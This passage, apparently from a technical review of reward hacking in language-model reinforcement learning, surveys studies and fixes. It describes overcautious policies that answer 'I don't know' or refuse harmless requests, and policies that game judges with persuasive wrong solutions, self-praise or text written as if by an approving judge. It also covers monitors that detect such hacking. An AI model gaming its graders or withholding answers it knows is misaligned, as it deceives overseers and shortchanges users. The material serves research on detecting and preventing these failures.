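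Lyu and colleagues tested empty texts, not hedges or omissions, and used one small policy on problems with whole-number answers. But the calculation should matter more for saying less, because models already do it often. Suppose a policy says "I don't know" on 6 percent of hard prompts and the judge wrongly accepts one in five of those answers. With 256 answers per step, as in their runs, that gives about three rewarded abstentions per step. Their starting policy would have produced fewer than 0.03 rewarded tricks per step even if the judge had accepted every trick. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, although that limit probably differs for other models and settings.

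### What to count during training

During training, the developer can have the policy answer the same few hundred test prompts at regular intervals. The average score alone isn't enough to detect the problem, because both reward hacking and real improvement raise it.

For long answers, the most direct measure is the number of correct, relevant claims per answer. If precision rises while this number falls, the policy is leaving out correct material along with its mistakes. The fact checker's errors affect the count, so if the checker rejects obscure but true claims, the count may not fall when the policy stops making them.

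For short answers, the developer should record how often the policy abstains on each kind of question. In an invented example, a test has 1,000 questions, 40 of them about repealed laws. The developer trains one model in two runs with different judges, and the second judge rejects nearly every answer about repealed laws.

| Measure | Before training | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 61.6% |
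| Correct, of questions answered | 72.5% | 79.1% | 78.0% |
| "I don't know", all questions | 10.4% | 20.7% | 21.0% |
| "I don't know", repealed laws | 10.0% | 17.5% | 100% |

In the first three rows, the two runs look similar and fairly successful. Only the last row shows that the second model no longer answers any of the 40 questions about repealed laws, although it used to get 30 of them right. The category is too small to change the totals by more than a few points, and the second model offsets part of the loss by answering more of the other questions.

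Ten questions per category would be enough to notice a loss this complete, because a model that abstains 20 percent of the time would decline ten in a row only about once in ten million tries. Knowing which categories to check is harder, since few developers would think of repealed laws. One way to find them is to list every question that the model answered correctly before training and now declines, and look for what those questions have in common. This method still misses any category that the test leaves out.

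Tracking how often the judge rejects correct answers during training can mislead a developer. The rate falls once the policy stops giving the answers that the judge rejects, which makes the judge appear to improve. It is safer to measure the rate on the policy's correct answers before training, separately for each category.

### The gap between two judges

A third measure is the difference between the training judge's score and that of a reference judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to study how this gap develops. They gave a judge a known bias by adding half a point to its normal score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. They also kept the normal score, so they could see exactly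 how much of the reward came from the bias.

They tracked two quantities:

- The reward gap, which is the average difference between the biased score and the normal one.
- Shortcut prevalence, which is the share of high-scoring answers that have the favored feature.

They define the start of reward hacking as the first step where both quantities, smoothed over time, exceed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often. Requiring both makes sense because either can mislead on its own. One judge may just be more generous than the other, and a feature may spread because it improves the answers.

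The small model Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On each of the two sets of prompts, it found a bias sooner if the favored feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues didn't plant a preference for brevity, but a policy might find one early because shorter answers often contain fewer mistakes.

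They also built an AI agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and scores, but not the bias, and compares answers from early and late in the run. Its best version found the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six, perhaps because a single answer that praises itself, or a single short one, can look normal. Since all six runs contained hacking, the test couldn't measure the agent's false alarm rate.

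A public benchmark can miss the problem. After training on instruction-following prompts with the self-praise bias, the model scored 23.7 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 percent after training without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers, it scored slightly higher with the bias than without it.

Ordinary training runs have no unbiased score, so a reference judge has to substitute for it. This works only if the reference judge doesn't share the training judge's weakness. The policy that refused to write essays fooled both judges, so no gap appeared between their scores.

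### Checking the judge against known answers

Checking against known correct answers avoids that weakness where such answers exist. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) used them to measure how quickly and thoroughly policies learned to fool judges on grade-school math problems. The judges received the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer.

The main measure is the fooled fraction,

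(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f is the share of the policy's wrong answers that the judge accepts and f₀ is the same share before training. It starts at 0 and reaches 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. Hacking begins when the fraction stays at 0.5 or more for two consecutive five-step periods, and the average over steps 101 to 150 shows how far it goes. The table covers a policy with half a billion weights after 150 steps.

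| Judge | Answers the judge accepts, before → after | Answers that are correct, before → after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

In two comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, the judge was fooled sooner when the difference in ability between judge and policy was larger. This contradicts some researchers' expectations about how that difference would determine how soon a judge is fooled. Within each model family, larger judges were fooled less thoroughly. Size wasn't a good guide across families, though, because judges with seven or eight billion weights ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

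Accuracy can fail to improve even when the judge is good. When Wang repeated the training with known answers as the reward, a larger policy, with 1.5 billion weights, gained about five points, but the small one showed no clear gain. The training may have been too short to teach the small policy anything. Developers can use a control run like this one to estimate how much improvement to expect.

Accuracy on the training answers can mislead in the other direction. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, but in the four that Wang checked, this was mostly because the policy picked its most likely answer more consistently. Those answers were hardly more accurate than before.

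In one pairing, Wang found that most of the wrong answers that fooled the judge, the small model Qwen3-0.6B, were fluent solutions of ordinary length, so a developer watching for shorter answers would have missed them. The judge also accepted 97 percent of the wrong solutions that hit the length limit before finishing. A developer might have noticed this before training by cutting some solutions short and checking whether the judge accepted them.

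The fooled fraction covers only wrong answers that the judge accepts, so it could be zero for a policy that stops answering because the judge rejects its correct answers.

### Comparing the trained model with the original

After training, a single accuracy figure can't show whether a model that abstains more has become better at knowing when it is right. A graph of accuracy against the share of questions answered is more informative. (Researchers often call it an accuracy–coverage curve, with "coverage" meaning the share of questions answered, not the content of each answer.)

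To draw the curve for the untrained model, the developer has it answer every question several times and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence. The developer then withholds the least confident answers step by step and measures accuracy at each level of abstention. The trained model already produces "I don't know" responses, so its results are a single point on the graph.

Suppose the trained model answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 480 right, for 80 percent accuracy, while the untrained model answers all 1,000 and gets 620 right, for 62 percent. If 510 of the untrained model's 600 most confident answers are correct, withholding its other 400 answers would have worked better than training. If only 450 are correct, training has improved either the model's choice of when to answer or the answers themselves.

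The developer can also make the trained model answer the questions it declined, for example by blocking the words "I don't know", as Yue and Vance did with the lost capitals. If the model gets as many of them right as it did before training, it still has the knowledge but no longer gives it in its answers. If it gets fewer right, training has damaged the knowledge too.

Since the curve averages over all questions, the model in the repealed-laws example could look fine on it. Drawing one curve per category solves this if the categories are large enough. For long answers, the developer can plot precision against the number of correct claims per answer instead.

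### What a public leaderboard shows

Outsiders can't probe the judges that trained commercial models, but they can measure how often the models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent evaluation company, asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. It also reports a "hallucination rate",

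wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted),

or the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer.

In late 2026, this rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest models, at maximum effort. Astra also answered a larger share of questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

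A low rate isn't good in itself, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1 percent. The number of correct answers matters too. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11 percent imply about 59 correct answers and fewer than 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1, with 68 percent correct and a net score of 46, must have given about 22 wrong answers per 100. Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point, and Fable scores higher if it is less.

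The hallucination rate doesn't measure what an answer omits. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a separate test of questions about code because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A model that guesses freely on short questions can still say too little in long answers.

Nor can these figures show which judge or reward caused the behavior. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. A reward for abstaining could have caused this, but so could a stricter judge, different training data or a change in how the model reasons before it answers. (The later 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't mean that guessing increased, because the October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.)

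To find the cause, a developer would have to train the same starting model twice, changing only the judge, and give both finished models the same questions. Someone with access only to the finished models can't make that comparison.

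## Fixes to the judge and the training loop

Some fixes suit only one kind of reward, such as a coverage term in a reward for factual precision. Others can work with many kinds of reward because they change how developers write the judge's criteria or how training uses the scores. Most experiments on these broader fixes tested whether they stop policies from padding answers or persuading a judge to accept wrong ones. Few measured whether the fix made answers too short or too cautious, so readers often have to infer that risk from the fix's design.

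### Attacking a rubric before training

A language model that writes a rubric from the user's request alone often leaves gaps. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for a question about the capital of France. The rubric checked only whether the answer named Paris, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

The RubricArmor method looks for gaps in a rubric before training. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails at the task. A separate call to the model, without the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious. The model then revises the rubric, and the method keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a final review approves the change. The cycle stops after seven rounds per rubric, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

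On nine sets of answer pairs, a judge using the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the model described possible flaws without writing a flawed answer.

The researchers also trained three Qwen models with three to seven billion weights and compared their answers with a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The repaired rubrics raised the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate from 15.6 to 24.3 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for the unrepaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three before training, the repaired rubrics beat the unrepaired ones by only 0.7 points.

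The repaired rubrics did not appear to make the models leave more out, and completeness scores rose for all three models on a separate set of medical questions. But the search for gaps could miss a rubric that favors short answers, because an attack counts only if the flawed answer gets full marks. An answer that omits one of five required items and scores 0.8 would not count, yet GRPO would reinforce it whenever the other answers in its group scored lower. A developer could catch such rubrics by also searching for short answers that outscore fuller ones.

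The method uses several model calls per round, but it only has to run once for each rubric, and most of the computation happens in the first three rounds. Any mistake in checking the flaws can end up in the finished rubric.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Even a good rubric gives the policy a fixed target. If a bulleted summary at the top always satisfies the criterion "well-organized", the policy can earn that point on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so such habits earn reward less reliably. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

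Hiding criteria adds the most noise to the reward for an answer whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose answer A leads its group by 4 points on one criterion, while B leads by 1 point on each of four. If training keeps each criterion half the time, both have an average lead of 2 points. But A's lead is always either 4 points or zero, so its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for B. The researchers offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

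They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from other collections. The researchers tracked two measures of reward hacking:

- The proxy–gold gap is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's score.
- The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the reference judge marks as unmet.

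The table gives results for the model with eight billion weights. Apart from the peak, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Questions and training | Reference score, peak | Reference score, late | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| Medical, half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3% |
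| Science, half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it hidden.

The medical improvement could be noise. When half the criteria were hidden, the four-billion-weight model's late medical score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in a repeat, compared with 23.2 without hiding. Most of the other results come from a single run. The science gain at eight billion weights is larger than the difference between those two runs, so it is better evidence.

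The method adds no judge calls, but hiding too much does harm. With 60 percent hidden, the medical score was slightly lower than with the full rubric. Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so a shortcut can keep earning points after one copy is hidden. Hiding similar criteria together improved the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Every criterion is equally likely to be hidden, so a rubric that favors short answers will still favor them on average. The policy in this study had the opposite problem, with every science answer running to the length limit late in training with the full rubric. Hiding half the criteria didn't make the answers lose useful content. By the reference judge's grading at step 600, the model met 55.9 percent of the science criteria asking for comparisons, versus 41.9 percent with the full rubric.

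### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike those they learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. On unusual answers its predictions are worse, and the method subtracts the error:

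cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error.

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the error costs about as much as computing the original score.

The researchers used the method to choose among finished answers from Llama-3.2-3B and did not test it in training. On grade-school mathematics, the accuracy of the reward model's choices peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent when it chose from 512 answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1 percent.

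The penalty can't make up for a reward model whose preferences are mostly wrong. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, with 512 candidate answers to choose from, it raised accuracy from 1.7 to 11.0 percent, but choosing the most familiar answer without the reward model gave 22.1 percent.

In training, the effect would depend on which answers count as typical. "Thank you." is a strange reply to a mathematics problem, so it would probably lose many points, but "I don't know" would probably lose few because it is common in some models' answers and its wording hardly varies. A policy trained on cautious scores could therefore drift toward stock refusals. Leaving refusals out of the typical answers might prevent this, but it could also penalize honest refusals.

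### Updating the judge as the policy changes

Developers can also update the scoring during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model fixed and add penalties as problems appear. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores, looks for habits that the reward model seems to favor, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge checks every answer against the current list and deducts half a point for each habit it finds. Penalties leave the list when the policy stops triggering them.

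The researchers trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, about three billion of them active at a time, to write counseling replies or short stories. Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the answers became formulaic. About 60 percent of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

| Test | Without penalties: peak → final | With penalties: peak → final |
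|---|---|---|
| MindEval (counseling) | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench (creative writing) | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also graded these counseling results, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. The run without penalties also declined from its peak when graded by a second model, Kimi-K3.

Retraining the reward model was less successful. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs to the original set of about 30,000, and in the new pairs the preferred answer avoided the bad habits. The new reward model was just as accurate on test pairs, but the policy learned to exploit it through mostly different habits, and its counseling score again rose and then fell.

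A blank reply would usually lose no points under these penalties, just as it would under a critic that only subtracts points, so the reward model would have to give it a low score. Answers were shorter with the penalties, but they don't seem to have lost substance. On MindEval, the late average for clinical accuracy and competence was 3.73 with penalties and 3.54 without. The language model could also write a penalty for leaving something out, but a missing fact is harder to spot across 32 answers than a repeated opening.

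The method can act on a habit only after it has appeared, and checking every answer takes more computing. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that a judge and a policy that change together may settle on a less visible form of reward hacking. A fixed set of human-graded answers would help a developer notice this.

### Adding an opponent

In debate training, a critic argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both solver and critic. It wrote a solution, then a critique of that solution of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

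The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic's reward was the rest. If six of the eight accepted it, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge by inserting text written as if by the judge or an approving critic. By 60 percent of the way through training, it did so almost every time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy fell after an early peak, but stayed close to its peak when a critic was included.

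| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. The steadier accuracy probably matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training. Two simpler changes did worse than the judge alone. One showed the judge two solutions at once, and the other made the policy write short numbered steps.

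Debate takes more training steps, partly because only about half the examples train the solver. The critic can also fool the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the experiment, reports that accuracy then collapsed. Even with the limit, critiques contained capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". A tight limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

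A critic helps only some judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate made judges more accurate in three of five pairings of models and tasks and didn't help in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The study didn't train a policy on the judges' verdicts.

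Kenton and colleagues report no measure of whether the solutions became shorter or more evasive. The policy couldn't score well by saying nothing, because it was penalized for omitting the final answer. The critic also pointed out skipped steps, which should have encouraged fuller solutions.

On open-ended tasks, debate could have the opposite effect. Every claim gives the critic something to attack, and if the judge considers only correctness, the critic gains nothing by pointing out that a correct answer says very little. The solver might then do best with a few safe claims. Asking the judge whether the answer meets the whole request would give the critic a reason to point out omissions.

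### Correcting for length

Developers can correct for length bias by penalizing the policy for each token or by removing the part of the score that rises with length. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention ODIN, a 2024 method that separates length from the rest of a reward model's score. Any such correction can penalize length too heavily, because longer answers often contain more of what the user wants.

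Suppose a judge's scores rise by an average of 0.4 points per 100 tokens, of which 0.3 reflects useful content and 0.1 reflects length alone. Subtracting the full 0.4 would remove the link between score and length, but a useful 100-token paragraph would then add nothing to the score on average, and a slightly less useful one would lower it. The right correction is 0.1, but a developer can't work that out from the scores and lengths alone. They could estimate it by padding answers without adding information and measuring how much the scores rise.

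A length penalty can also have side effects, such as making the small Llama model more confident and less accurate. Adjusting only the evaluation for length is safer because it doesn't affect the policy during training. In the *Rubric Armor* experiments, the best competing method gave the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model a slightly higher win rate than repaired rubrics did, 40.0 against 39.6 percent. After the adjustment for length, repaired rubrics led by 33.6 to 31.9 percent. But the adjustment doesn't measure whether an answer is good. The irrelevant text tested on AlpacaEval 2.0 won most comparisons even after the adjustment.

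### Matching repairs to failures

The table lists the best-supported repair for each main failure. In many cases the support is a single study.

| Failure | Repair | Weights in the model tested | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual reward favors a few safe claims | Also reward the number of supported claims | 8 billion | Favors true but irrelevant facts |
| Answers fill up with irrelevant facts | Also compare each answer with a reference answer | 8 billion | A shortened reproduction found little gain |
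| Correct claims disappear along with wrong ones | Train the model to drop its least certain claims | 4–14 billion | Some correct claims probably still disappear |
| The policy plans without solving, or replies "Thank you." | Credit by the worst step, plus known answers for some problems | 1.5–7 billion | Overweighting the step scores still causes collapse |
| An agent keeps working and never finishes | Phase out the scores for single turns | 9 billion | One run per setting |
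| A critic invents faults | Have a second model check its complaints | Over 600 billion | No test of whether vague proofs escape criticism |
| Revisions remove good material | None of the tested fixes worked | Mostly undisclosed | Problem unsolved |
| The policy answers "I don't know" to everything | Make the reward for abstaining depend on difficulty | 7–8 billion | More wrong answers |
| A judge silences one kind of question | Reward agreement with the model's own majority vote | 7–8 billion | Keeps the model's consistent mistakes |
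| A judge marks down honest doubt | Score a stated confidence separately | 7 billion | Confidence is less accurate on new kinds of question |
| A judge accepts empty openings | Train the judge on cut-off answers | 7 billion (the judge) | Untested phrases may still work |
| The policy refuses harmless requests | Reward helpfulness within safety limits | Undisclosed (GPT-5) | A judge may believe an invented rule |
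| A judge prefers hedged descriptions | Score answers from the model's internal activations | 7 billion | Can favor mentioning fewer real objects |
| A judge prefers longer answers | Subtract points for length | Small Llama model | More confident answers and less accurate recall |
| Formatting makes wrong answers pass | Shorten the grading instructions | 4 billion | The failure appeared in only one of 16 runs |
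| A rubric has gaps | Test it against flawed answers before training | 3–7 billion | Misses short answers that earn partial credit |
| The policy learns a template that fits every rubric | Hide some criteria at each step | 1.7–8 billion | Slows the decline without stopping it |
| A reward model's quirks spread through the answers | Add penalties during training | 35 billion | Acts only after a habit appears |
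| A judge accepts persuasive wrong solutions | Add a critic with a word limit | Undisclosed (Gemini 2.5 Flash class) | The critic can fool the judge |
| A reward model picks odd answers from a large sample | Lower the scores of unfamiliar answers | 3 billion | Untested in training |
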